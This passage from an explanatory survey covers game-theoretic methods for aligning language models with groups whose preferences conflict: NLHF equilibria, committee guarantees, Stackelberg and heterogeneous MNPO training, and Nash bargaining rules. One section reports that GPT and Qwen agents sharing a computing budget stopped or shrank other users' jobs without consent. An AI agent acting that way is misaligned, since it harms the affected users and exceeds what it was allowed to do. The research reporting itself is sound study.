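Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, object that the NLHF policy is already an equilibrium of the many-player game when payoffs are averages of pairwise win rates. Suppose every opponent plays the NLHF policy π⋆. If a player switches to another policy π, every term in the average is P(π ≻ π⋆), so the player's average win rate is also P(π ≻ π⋆). This is at most 1/2, which the player already gets by playing π⋆.

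The converse also holds. If everyone plays the same policy and nobody can gain by switching, then no other policy beats it more than half the time, so it is also an equilibrium of the two-player game. The same is true when both games include the penalty. The many-player game therefore has exactly the same symmetric equilibria as NLHF, however many players there are.

The update rule leads to the same conclusion. If all n players start from the same model, the geometric mean of the opponents' policies is that model, and the average win rate against the opponents equals the win rate against that model. Every player then makes the same update as in two-player self-play, so the players remain identical. In the three-response example, a hundred players would still all end up answering A, and the minority would still get nothing.

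MNPO's empirical gains do not contradict this. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that training against diverse opponents worked better, but they point out that different opponents break the symmetry, so the training no longer solves the original game. Past versions of the model probably help by steadying training, much as other anchors do in two-player methods. Better optimization is useful to a developer, but it gives no reason to expect better coverage of different groups.

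### Committees instead of single winners

Adding players can change the result if the game's objective also changes. For example, the model could offer several responses and let each user keep the one they like best. The goal is then to find a set of responses such that few users would prefer one outside it, rather than a single response that beats all others.

Voting theorists know this as the problem of choosing a committee. Elkind, Lang and Saffidine call a committee a Condorcet winning set if, for every outside candidate, fewer than half of the voters prefer that candidate to every member. In the three-group cycle, no single response qualifies, because two thirds of people prefer one of the others to it. But the pair A and B qualifies, because only group 3 prefers C to both.

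Two members are not always enough. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, showed that six always are, regardless of the number of candidates or voters. Song, Nguyen and Lin then reduced the number to five in *A few good choices* (2025). Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof:

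1. For any number t between 0 and 1, there is a distribution D over candidates that no candidate dominates. For every candidate a, at most a fraction 1 − t of voters prefer a to a random draw from D with probability greater than t.
2. Draw k committee members from D. A member "covers" a voter if every candidate whom the voter likes better beats a random draw from D, in that voter's eyes, with probability greater than t. Each draw fails to cover a given voter with probability at most t, so all k draws fail with probability at most tᵏ.
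3. Some committee therefore leaves at most a fraction tᵏ of voters uncovered. Anyone who prefers a to this whole committee is either uncovered or one of the voters in step 1, so at most 1 − t + tᵏ of voters do.

With the best choice of t, this bound is 46.5% for five members but about 53% for four, so the argument does not work for fewer than five. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, October 2026) still described it as unknown whether three or four members always suffice. Its computer search showed that three are enough when there are at most eight candidates.

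Random committees have a better worst-case guarantee than fixed ones. For some electorates, every fixed committee of size k leaves out a candidate whom nearly 2/(k + 1) of voters prefer to all its members. With a suitable random committee, that share is at most 1/(k + 1) on average for any candidate. Random committees are also easy to produce with language models, since a developer can sample from a policy k times.

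### The (k + 1)-player game

Cai and Zheng build a game whose equilibrium is a policy to sample from in this way. Each of the k + 1 players submits a policy, and each policy generates one response. A randomly chosen person picks a favorite among the responses, and a player's payoff is the probability that its response is the favorite. A response therefore earns nothing from a person who prefers any of the others, whereas under MNPO it earns credit separately for each rival it beats.

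Let π⋆ be a policy that forms an equilibrium when all k + 1 players use it. Then, for any rival policy, k independent samples from π⋆ include a response that a random person likes at least as much as the rival's response with probability at least k/(k + 1). The proof is short:

1. Such an equilibrium exists. The game is symmetric, the set of policies is closed, bounded and convex, and each payoff is linear in the player's own policy, so a standard theorem applies.
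2. At the equilibrium, all k + 1 responses are independent draws from π⋆. At most one of them can be strictly better than the rest for a given person, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be that one. Each player therefore wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
3. No player can gain by switching, so a rival that faces k samples from π⋆ also wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
4. In all other cases, the person likes one of the k samples at least as much as the rival's response.

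Identical responses tie in step 2. In Cai and Zheng's basic definition, nobody wins a tie. They also analyze a version that picks a winner at random among the tied responses, and the guarantee holds for both. The calculations below break ties at random, because this makes the game exactly NLHF when k = 1.

Take the three-response example with k = 2, and suppose that the equilibrium policy answers A with probability a and C with probability c = 1 − a. Consider a player who always answers A. A majority member picks that player's response with probability (1 + c + c²)/3, allowing for ties with other players who answer A. A minority member picks it only if all three responses are A, and then one time in three, which gives a²/3. At equilibrium the total must equal 1/3:

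0.6 · (1 + c + c²)/3 + 0.4 · a²/3 = 1/3.

This simplifies to c² = 0.2c, so c is either 0 or 0.2. It can't be 0, because a player who switched to C would then win the whole minority, or 40% of people, which is more than a third. So the policy answers A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. It never uses the compromise B, because a player who switched to B would win 0.6c² + 0.4a² = 0.28, which is less than 1/3.

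The table below shows the same calculation for other values of k. The last column is the share of people who find a response at least as good as the most damaging rival's.

| Samples k | Guarantee k/(k + 1) | Probability of A and C per sample | Sets that include A | Sets that include C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100%, 0% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 80%, 20% | 96% | 36% | 72% |
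| 4 | 80% | 64%, 36% | 98% | 83% | 92% |

As k grows, the probabilities approach 60% and 40%, the sizes of the two groups. The minority gains a lot, and the majority loses almost nothing, because a few samples nearly always include an A.

Sampling the NLHF policy repeatedly does not raise its lowest win rate, which stays at 60%, because the policy answers A every time. A user who asks for four responses gets A four times. In Cai and Zheng's general version of this example, a bare majority prefers one of two responses. If that majority is 51%, the NLHF policy satisfies only 51% of people against the other response, however many samples it produces.

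### Why no method can guarantee more, and what the guarantee costs

No method can guarantee a win rate above k/(k + 1), even one that chooses its k responses jointly. Cai and Zheng prove this with a population in which every possible ranking of m responses is equally common. A set of k responses contains at most k of the m, so at least one response appears in it with probability at most k/m. When that response is absent, 1/(k + 1) of people prefer it to every response in the set, or more if the set has repeats. The win rate against it is therefore at most k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m), which approaches k/(k + 1) as m grows.

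This worst case assumes a population with no structure, and real groups may be easier to serve. In the three-response example, a model that always offered A and C would give everyone their favorite with just two responses, whereas two independent samples include C only 36% of the time. Independent samples can repeat a response, which wastes a sample. Cai and Zheng nonetheless prefer them for practical reasons. Choosing k responses jointly from m possible ones means optimizing over up to mᵏ combinations, while standard training pipelines produce one response at a time and independent samples can run in parallel. The joint approach also trains a k-response policy against a one-response policy, so self-play would need two different models.

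The guarantee is weak for small groups. If a group makes up a share g of the population and has one favorite response, the guarantee implies only that the samples omit this response with probability at most 1/((k + 1)g). For a group of 10%, it takes 99 samples to guarantee inclusion at least nine times out of ten. With k = 4, a policy can satisfy the guarantee while completely ignoring a group of up to 20%, though an equilibrium may treat the group better.

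A developer also has to know in advance how many responses users will see. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the guarantee for k samples still satisfies at least ℓ/(k + 1) of people when it produces only ℓ < k responses. A policy built for four samples but used for one therefore has a guarantee of 20%, compared with 50% for NLHF. Someone must also choose among the responses, but users may not want to read several answers, and an automatic selector can make mistakes, as Cai and Zheng note. They report no experiments with language models, so we don't know how large the benefit is in practice.

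When k is 2 or more, this game also needs more detailed data, because pairwise win rates are not enough to compute its payoffs. In the earlier population, half of people rank A over B over C and half rank them in reverse, so every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 and B is nobody's favorite. If all six rankings are equally common, every comparison still splits 50–50, but B is the favorite of a third of people. A shared preference model for this game must therefore predict choices among k + 1 responses. Training it requires asking people to pick the best of several responses or tracking each person's answers, but it does not require group labels.

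### Changing the order of moves

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) returns to two players but has them move in turn, an arrangement economists call a Stackelberg game. A Leader writes a response y. A Follower sees y and writes a second response y′ meant to beat it. The Leader's payoff is P(y ≻ y′) minus a penalty for moving away from its reference model. The Follower has the opposite goal and its own penalty.

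The Leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the Follower sees the actual response before answering. Without penalties, its best choice is the response that wins the most votes against its strongest challenger. In the three-group cycle, A wins only group 1's votes against its strongest challenger, C. B and C likewise win only the votes of groups 2 and 3 against theirs, so the Leader picks the largest group's favorite. In the 34–33–33 population it always answers A, whereas the maximal lottery divides its answers almost evenly. Pásztor and colleagues value this consistency, but it brings back the sudden switches between responses that the lottery avoids.

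The Follower is more useful to an individual user who rejects the first answer. It replies to A with C, to C with B and to B with A, so repeated requests go through the whole cycle. If the Leader's first response is random, a user with one favorite response sees it within two attempts 67% of the time and always within three. With independent samples from the NLHF policy, the user sees it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time.

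This works because of the cycle. The three-response example has no cycle, since A beats both alternatives. The Leader therefore answers A, and the Follower's best response is to repeat A and tie. A minority user who keeps asking for something else keeps getting A. Changing the order of moves doesn't help this user because both players are still scored by the same pooled preferences.

Experiments give some support for using the method to improve answers. Pásztor and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with preferences estimated from a human-annotated data set. The same network served as both Leader and Follower, with a prompt asking for an improved answer when it was the Follower. The Leader tied with a model trained by Nash-MD, while the Follower beat that model in 59% of comparisons and beat the Leader in 60.5%. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AlpacaEval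 win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. However, the Follower's accuracy on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 67% to 62%.

### What interchangeable players cannot represent

Symmetry has two practical advantages. First, one network can play every role, which limits the compute needed for training. Second, the payoff at a symmetric equilibrium is known or bounded before anyone collects data. It is 1/2 with two players, and at most 1/(k + 1) when k + 1 players compete to be the favorite. The guarantees follow from this value because no rival can earn more than the equilibrium payoff. Without symmetry, no such value is available in advance, so the guarantees can't be derived this way.

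But as in NLHF, every player's payoff in these games measures its success with the whole population, so no player can represent a particular group. The (k + 1)-player game helps the minority only because a response can win by being the favorite of 40% of people.

Like NLHF, the (k + 1)-player game does not account for strength of preference. Even if B is worth 0.99 to both groups in the three-response example, the two-sample policy never produces it. Majority members find their favorite among the two samples 96% of the time and minority members 36% of the time; otherwise, both samples are worth nothing to them. Always answering B would give everyone 0.99 with a single response.

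Cai and colleagues make a related distinction between two uses of game theory in alignment. The first is to test a policy against others to make it robust, and the second is to combine the values of conflicting parties in a fair and stable way. The symmetric games serve the first purpose. The second requires players' payoffs to come from different preference models, as in a variant of MNPO that lacks the original's equilibrium guarantees.

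## Giving each group its own payoff: general-sum games

A game can represent groups directly by making each group a player with its own payoff. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, each player i from 1 to n chooses a strategy πᵢ and receives the payoff Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ). Here, a strategy is a policy that the group trains or submits. As before, the policies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching alone. NLHF is the two-player case with payoffs P(π₁ ≻ π₂) and P(π₂ ≻ π₁). When the payoffs come from different preference models, their total can vary between outcomes, which makes the game general-sum. Groups can then gain or lose together, but most of the argument for the 50% guarantee no longer holds.

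### What happens to the 50% guarantee

Suppose that each group in the three-response example trains its own policy and judges it by its own preferences. The majority's payoff is the probability that a majority member prefers its policy's response to the minority's. The minority's payoff is the equivalent probability for a minority member. If people always pick the response they value more, the payoffs are as follows, with the majority's first:

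| | Minority trains A | Minority trains B | Minority trains C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority trains A | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Majority trains B | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Majority trains C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

The two groups have opposite tastes, but their payoffs are identical in every cell. Each group gains when it beats a policy it dislikes, and the other group gains equally from the same result. The pairs (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C) are all equilibria because both groups already receive the highest possible payoff.

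Three properties of two-player constant-sum games helped to make the NLHF equilibrium a sensible target, and general-sum games can lack all of them.

**Interchangeable strategies.** In a constant-sum game, if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. Here (B, C) and (A, B) are equilibria, but if the majority follows the first and the minority the second, both train B. This is not an equilibrium, because each gets only ½ and would do better by switching to its favorite.

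The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, but a policy in a general-sum equilibrium may not. In the equilibrium (B, C), the majority trains B, which would lose every comparison if the minority switched from C to A. The majority could guarantee itself a win rate of at least ½ by training A, but the equilibrium condition does not require this.

**Equal value.** Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game. This happens to be true in the table above too, but not under other rules. Suppose the developer releases a response only if both groups submit it, and otherwise the model refuses to answer, which is worth 0 to both groups. Agreement on A, B or C is then an equilibrium, with payoffs of (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55) and (0, 1). The deadlock in which the majority submits A and the minority submits C is also an equilibrium, because neither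 group can gain by switching alone.

A more basic problem is that the equilibria of the game in the table are pairs of policies, so a developer who has to release one model for everybody can't tell from (A, C) whether to release A, C or something else. The payoffs are also a poor guide to how well the groups fare. In (B, C) the majority has a perfect score, although its own policy gives it a value of only 0.55.

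### Equilibria that are worse for everyone

The developer could produce a shared policy by combining what the groups submit. Suppose the released model follows each group's submission half the time, and each group's payoff is the average value it gets from the model. The payoffs for the relevant submissions are:

| | Minority submits B | Minority submits C |
|---|---|---|
| Majority submits A | 0.775, 0.275 | 0.5, 0.5 |
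| Majority submits B | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.275, 0.775 |

Each group controls only its own half of the answers, so it does best by submitting its favorite, whatever the other group does. The unique equilibrium is therefore (A, C), and both groups get 0.5. Both would get 0.55 if each submitted B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave every player worse off. This cannot happen in a two-player constant-sum game, because anything better for one player is worse for the other.

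The loss can be much larger. If B were worth 0.99 to both groups, the equilibrium would still give them 0.5 each. With ten groups that each value the others' favorites at 0, each group would get 0.1, even if some compromise were worth almost 1 to all of them.

Weighting the submissions by group size does not fix this. The model would then answer A 60% of the time and C 40%, giving the majority 0.6 and the minority 0.4. Both groups would do better if it answered A 15% of the time and B 85%, which would give them about 0.62 and 0.47. To reach such outcomes, the groups need either a binding agreement, which is the subject of bargaining theory, or a developer who chooses the compromise for them.

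### Heterogeneous MNPO

Wu and colleagues tried a general-sum game on language models by giving each player in MNPO its own reward model. Player i tries to beat the other policies according to reward model rᵢ, while staying close to the reference model. In each round, its policy πᵢ writes two responses to a prompt, and rᵢ picks a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻. Training then reduces the distance between these two quantities:

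log(πᵢ(y⁺)/πᵢ(y⁻)) − Σ λⱼ · log(πⱼ(y⁺)/πⱼ(y⁻)), summed over the other players j, and

η · (rᵢ(y⁺) − rᵢ(y⁻)).

Player i should favor the winner more strongly than its opponents do, by a margin that depends on its own reward model. The weights λⱼ set how much each opponent counts, and η scales the margin.

A simplified case shows where a compromise could come from. Suppose there are two players, each puts the same weight λ on the other, and both fit their targets exactly. Then log π₁ = λ · log π₂ + η · r₁ plus a constant, and the same holds with the players swapped. Substituting one equation into the other gives, for λ below 1,

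log π₁ = η · (r₁ + λ · r₂) / (1 − λ²) + constant.

So each policy behaves as if the developer had trained it on its own group's scores plus λ times the other group's. If the scores in the three-response example equal the groups' values, each policy ranks its own group's favorite first when λ is small, and both rank B first when λ is above about 0.82. The compromise therefore depends on λ, a training setting, because the players' payoffs don't reward pleasing the other group. It also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling r₂ doubles the second group's influence.

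Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal convergence guarantee, because MNPO's guarantee relied on the game being constant-sum. An equilibrium exists for a finite list of responses, since each player's payoff is concave in its own policy, but the theory does not show that training reaches it. They define a duality gap for each player, the most it could gain by switching policy while the others stay fixed, but their experiments report benchmark scores instead.

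The method produces one policy per reward model. Wu and colleagues trained three, using the reward models ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM, and compared them with ordinary MNPO, which used only ArmoRM:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| Heterogeneous, ArmoRM | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| Heterogeneous, Skywork | 56.01 | 50.34 | 7.40 |
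| Heterogeneous, Athene | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

All three policies beat ordinary MNPO on MT-Bench, two do on AlpacaEval, and none does on Arena-Hard. The Athene policy has the best AlpacaEval score, but this may be because Athene is a better reward model for that benchmark. The fairest comparison is between the two policies that learned from ArmoRM, whose AlpacaEval scores differ by only 0.36 points. Using three players instead of two raised AlpacaEval scores by 1.8 to 3.9 points, but it also added a reward model.

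GPT-5-mini judged all the policies, so the evaluation again relies on a single preference model and doesn't measure how each group fares. Scoring every policy with every group's preferences would be more informative, because it would show whether one group's gain is another's loss. The three reward models are also general-purpose measures of quality, and they probably agree much more often than groups with opposed interests would.

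### Models that choose which groups to serve

In *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the players are models that compete for an audience on social media. Each model chooses how much weight to give each of several groups, and answers with a mixture of the corresponding group models. These are language models trained on the opinions or writing of one group each. If wᵢ is model i's list of weights, its payoff is

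α · (a · wᵢ) − κ · (wᵢᵀCwᵢ) − ρ · Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over the other models j.

The first term rewards the model for serving large groups, with each group's population share given in the list a. The second penalizes inconsistency, measured with a matrix C of how differently the groups answer. The third penalizes overlap with other models, since similar accounts compete for the same attention. A platform can influence the three coefficients through its ranking and recommendation rules.

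If an equilibrium gives every group some weight, no model can gain by shifting a little weight from one group to another. The marginal payoff must then be the same for all groups. Call it z. Apart from a few exceptional coefficient values, all M models must also choose the same weights w, so

α · a − 2κ · Cw − (M − 1)ρ · w = z · **1**, and therefore

w = (2κC + (M − 1)ρI)⁻¹ (α · a − z · **1**),

where **1** is a list of ones, I is the identity matrix, and z takes the value that makes the weights sum to 1. If the formula gives any group a weight of zero or less, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

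With a 60% majority and a 40% minority, the inconsistency term is the same for every choice of weights, and the formula simplifies to

weight on the majority = 1/2 + α / (10 · (M − 1) · ρ).

Two models with α = ρ give the majority 60% of the weight and the minority 40%. If α is five times ρ, the minority's weight falls to zero. More competitors or a stronger penalty for overlap moves the weights toward an even split.

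This game has other equilibria that the formula does not give. With two models and α = ρ = 1, one can serve only the majority and the other only the minority. Leaving out the constant inconsistency term, their payoffs are then 0.6 and 0.4, compared with zero for each when both use the 60–40 mixture. Neither model can gain by switching groups, because the overlap would reduce its payoff by more than the new audience would add. Each group also has a model devoted to it. But there are two such equilibria, and the game does not determine which model gets the larger audience.

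Wang and colleagues used existing group models for political leanings and regional cultures, and trained their own for personality traits. They measured how much the groups' models differed and calculated the equilibrium for many coefficient settings, but did not have the models compete for a real audience. They call a group excluded when its weight is below 5%, and found exclusion across whole regions of settings. Strong consistency penalties excluded the groups that disagreed most with the others. In one case the excluded group was neuroticism, the largest category in the personality data. Increasing the penalty for overlap reduced exclusion in their main example.

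The finding that middle-of-the-road groups fare best partly reflects how the penalty is defined. Each diagonal entry of C is the sum of a group's differences from all the others. A model that serves only one group is still penalized by this amount, even though it never contradicts itself. The diagonal entries help make the payoff concave, which is necessary for the calculation, but they also penalize serving an unusual group at all.

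Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models make exclusion worse. On the personality data, exclusion occurred in 4.5% of settings for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and 0.5% for its non-reasoning counterpart. These figures omit settings where no equilibrium gives every group some weight, although Wang and colleagues define those settings as exclusion. Their published rates imply that about 10% of settings were omitted for the reasoning model and 55% for the other, so including them would reverse the comparison. At 7 billion parameters, the omitted shares are similar for both models, and the reasoning model still does worse (3.7% against 0.2%).

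### Competition for users

Groups have more influence when they can choose between models. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that want to steer users' decisions, such as a drug manufacturer whose chatbot advises doctors. The companies first commit to their models, and then each user picks the most helpful one.

Suppose a company's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Suppose also that each user's interests are a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights. If companies can offer different models to different users, every equilibrium then serves each user about as well as a fully aligned model would, provided that model uses only information that all the companies have. The argument is by contradiction:

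1. If a user did worse than this, the weighted sum would be lower than under the aligned model. At least one company's part for that user would therefore be lower too.
2. That company could offer the user the aligned model. The user would accept, and the company's part would rise.
3. The company's models for other users would stay the same, so nothing would offset the gain. The original situation was therefore not an equilibrium.

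Step 3 fails if each company must offer the same model to everyone, because a more helpful model might also lead other users to decisions the company dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct an example in which all companies withhold essentially all useful information, although every user would benefit from it. They also test the assumption on opinion survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Weighted sums of the models' interests approximated the groups' interests well, especially with many models, but some groups were harder to match.

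### One agent per user

People increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents, which may have to share resources with other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator that serves everyone. They used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs;
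- programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline;
- patients compete for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- friends or colleagues share a food order or a booking.

The table shows the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could communicate. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a percentage of the highest achievable value. The clinic row gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

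| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

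Most of the failures that Paliskara and colleagues describe did not come from clever selfishness, although this looks like the prisoner's dilemma above. When teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, users' requests were nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47–67% of the time. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 orders, compared with 45.5% for running them again. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message one another (81% against 69.5%).

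Agents can also fail to coordinate when they want the same thing. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between resource A, which could complete six jobs, and resource B, which could complete two. In one condition, all nine chose A in all 24 runs. Any agent would have done better by switching to B, so this was not an equilibrium. The best outcomes require agents to take different roles, but these agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices.

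Clear rules helped teams in *Worse Together*. Merge-queue teams that had a leader and knew the priority order reached 97% of the best achievable value. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%, above the coordinator, though a coordinator with the same instructions might also have improved. So separate agents don't necessarily do worse, but users who bring their own agents to a shared workspace can't assume that anyone has set such rules.

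A higher group score is not always better for individual users, either. With the shared computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. The score measures total value according to priorities the researchers assigned, so it assumes how much each user's work should count, which is what groups with opposed preferences disagree about.

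### When the groups do not choose policies

In ordinary preference training, the groups only answer comparison questions and don't control any policy. Because no group can switch policy, the fact that none would gain by switching is a weak reason to choose an equilibrium.

The players in NLHF are also only a training device, but its 50% guarantee is useful even if nobody plays the game. General-sum equilibria have no comparable guarantee. In the mixture game, a developer who knows the groups' values can see that B is better for both groups than the equilibrium, and can release B. Simulating the game would reproduce a loss that arises only because the groups act separately.

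Equilibrium analysis is more useful when separate parties actually make choices, such as competing companies, users' agents, or groups deciding how truthfully to report their preferences. It can then predict the effect of a rule before anyone adopts it. But an equilibrium may not exist. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) discusses a 1982 example by the economist Roger Myerson in which two organizations design incentives for their own members. Whether one organization's scheme gives its members a reason to be honest depends on the other's scheme, and a tiny change in one can make the other unworkable, so no exact equilibrium exists.

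Cai and colleagues describe an alternative to a game for a developer who controls the model. The developer chooses one policy π to maximize F(U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)), where F combines the groups' payoffs into a single number. If F rises whenever any group's payoff rises, the chosen policy is Pareto efficient, so the developer avoids the loss in the mixture game. But in choosing F, the developer must also decide how much one group may lose for another's benefit. In the three-response example, an average weighted by group size favors A, while a rule that protects the worst-off group favors B.

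## Bargaining and welfare rules for one shared policy

A developer can choose a shared policy by asking what the groups would agree to if each could refuse. This is the subject of bargaining theory, which began with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). The paper considers two parties, such as an employer and a labor union, who can both gain by cooperating but disagree about how.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

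A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that some policy can produce. In the three-response example, it is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55) and (0, 1), because a policy can mix A, B and C in any proportions. The disagreement point d gives the payoffs if the groups don't agree. We assume for now that the model then refuses to answer, which is worth 0 to both groups.

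Since each group can refuse, an acceptable policy must give it at least its disagreement payoff. The policy should also be Pareto efficient, which rules out mixing A with C, as in the mixture game. But the efficient policies still range from always A to always C. To choose among them, Nash stated four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, now known as axioms:

1. **Pareto efficiency.** No other feasible policy makes one group better off without making the other worse off.
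2. **Symmetry.** If swapping the groups leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
3. **Scale invariance.** Multiplying a group's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the chosen policy.
4. **Contraction independence.** If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same.

Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the feasible point that maximizes the product of the gains,

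(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the groups' payoffs. The proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this.
2. No feasible point has payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a little of it into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1.
3. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose efficient edge lies on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry require the choice to be (1, 1).
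4. Removing the extra options brings back the original set, which still contains (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) remains the choice.

In the three-response example, the rule selects B, whose product is 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. The product is 0.25 for the even mix of A and C, and zero for A or C alone. If B were worth only 0.3 to each group, the rule would select the even mix. NLHF without a penalty selects A in both cases.

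In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash derived the product solution from a model of the negotiation itself as well as from axioms. Kıbrıs's *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008) describes a version in which each party demands a payoff, and incompatible demands probably lead to disagreement. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. The equilibrium of a game of alternating offers also approaches it as the players become more patient. So, unlike in the mixture game, separate players can reach an efficient compromise under suitable rules. However, these models assume that the players know each other's preferences.

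The symmetry axiom gives both groups equal influence regardless of size. Without it, the other axioms allow weighted versions of the rule, which maximize (u₁ − d₁)^w₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^w₂. Setting the weights to the population shares, 0.6 and 0.4, amounts to multiplying the gains of all individuals, so that each person counts once. If the policy answers A with probability p and B otherwise, the majority gets 0.55 + 0.45p and the minority gets 0.55(1 − p). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

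0.6 · 0.45 / (0.55 + 0.45p) = 0.4 / (1 − p), so p = 1/9.

The policy therefore answers A one time in nine and B otherwise, which gives the majority 0.6 and the minority 0.489.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

Alternatives to Nash's rule include the utilitarian rule, which maximizes average utility, and the egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smallest gain over the disagreement point. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that gives every group the same fraction of its highest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. The table shows what each rule picks when disagreement is worth zero to every group.

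| Rule | Comparison between groups that it needs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, weighted by size | One group's gain against another's loss | A |
| Egalitarian | One group's gain against another's gain | B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | None | B |
| Nash, equal weights | None | B |
| Nash, 60/40 weights | None | 1/9 A, 8/9 B |

To see why the comparisons matter, suppose the minority has the same preferences but reports its values on a scale from 0 to 2, so that B is worth 1.1 to it and C is worth 2. The utilitarian rule now switches from A to C, because C's weighted average is 0.8 and A's is 0.6. The egalitarian rule instead shifts toward the majority, because the minority's reported payoff from B is higher. The policy now answers A about 35% of the time, and the minority's payoff falls from 0.55 to about 0.35 on the original scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices don't change.

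Those last two rules differ over contraction independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's rule can leave a group worse off when the available options improve for that group. Suppose the equal-weight Nash rule picks B, which is worth 0.75 to each group, and then a new response D is added that is worth 1 to the majority and 0.7 to the minority. Nash's rule switches to D, since 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75. The minority loses 0.05, even though adding D raises the most it could get at any given positive payoff for the majority. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule mixes D with C, which gives each group about 0.77.

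However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice can depend on responses that the model never uses. If a developer bans C in the original example, Nash's rule still picks B. But the ban lowers the minority's best possible payoff from 1 to 0.55, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky policy starts answering A 31% of the time, which gives the minority less. A developer who often bans unsafe responses may therefore prefer Nash's rule, because banning responses that its policy doesn't use won't change its choice.

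### Moving the disagreement point

The calculations so far assumed that disagreement means no answer. The groups might instead fall back on the reference model, on a random choice between their favorites, or on a policy already in use:

| Fallback | Fallback payoffs | Nash, equal weights | Nash, 60/40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0, 0 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.6, 0.489 |
| Uniform mix of A, B and C | 0.517, 0.517 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.553, 0.546 |
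| 60% A, 40% C | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.636, 0.444 | 0.644, 0.436 |
| Always A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The uniform mix, used as the fallback, is a simple stand-in for an unbiased reference model. It nearly removes the majority's advantage from the 60/40 weights, because the weights only affect how the groups divide their gains over the fallback. Both groups start at 0.517, so there is little left to divide.

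If the fallback is A, bargaining is pointless, because the majority would refuse any change, since it would make them worse off. Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both parties can gain. If a developer first trains a policy with NLHF and then lets the groups bargain over improvements, the minority gains nothing from the bargaining.

The utilitarian rule ignores the fallback. When the fallback is the uniform mix, the rule still picks A, which cuts the minority's payoff from 0.517 to zero. The minority would refuse this if it could. Restricting the rule to policies that every group accepts would prevent that outcome.

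### Principals with different beliefs

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) is an early application of these ideas to AI. It considers two parties, such as companies or nations, that might build one AI system together instead of competing with separate ones. If they can't agree on what the system should do, they may end up in an arms race, so Critch wanted to make such agreements easier to reach.

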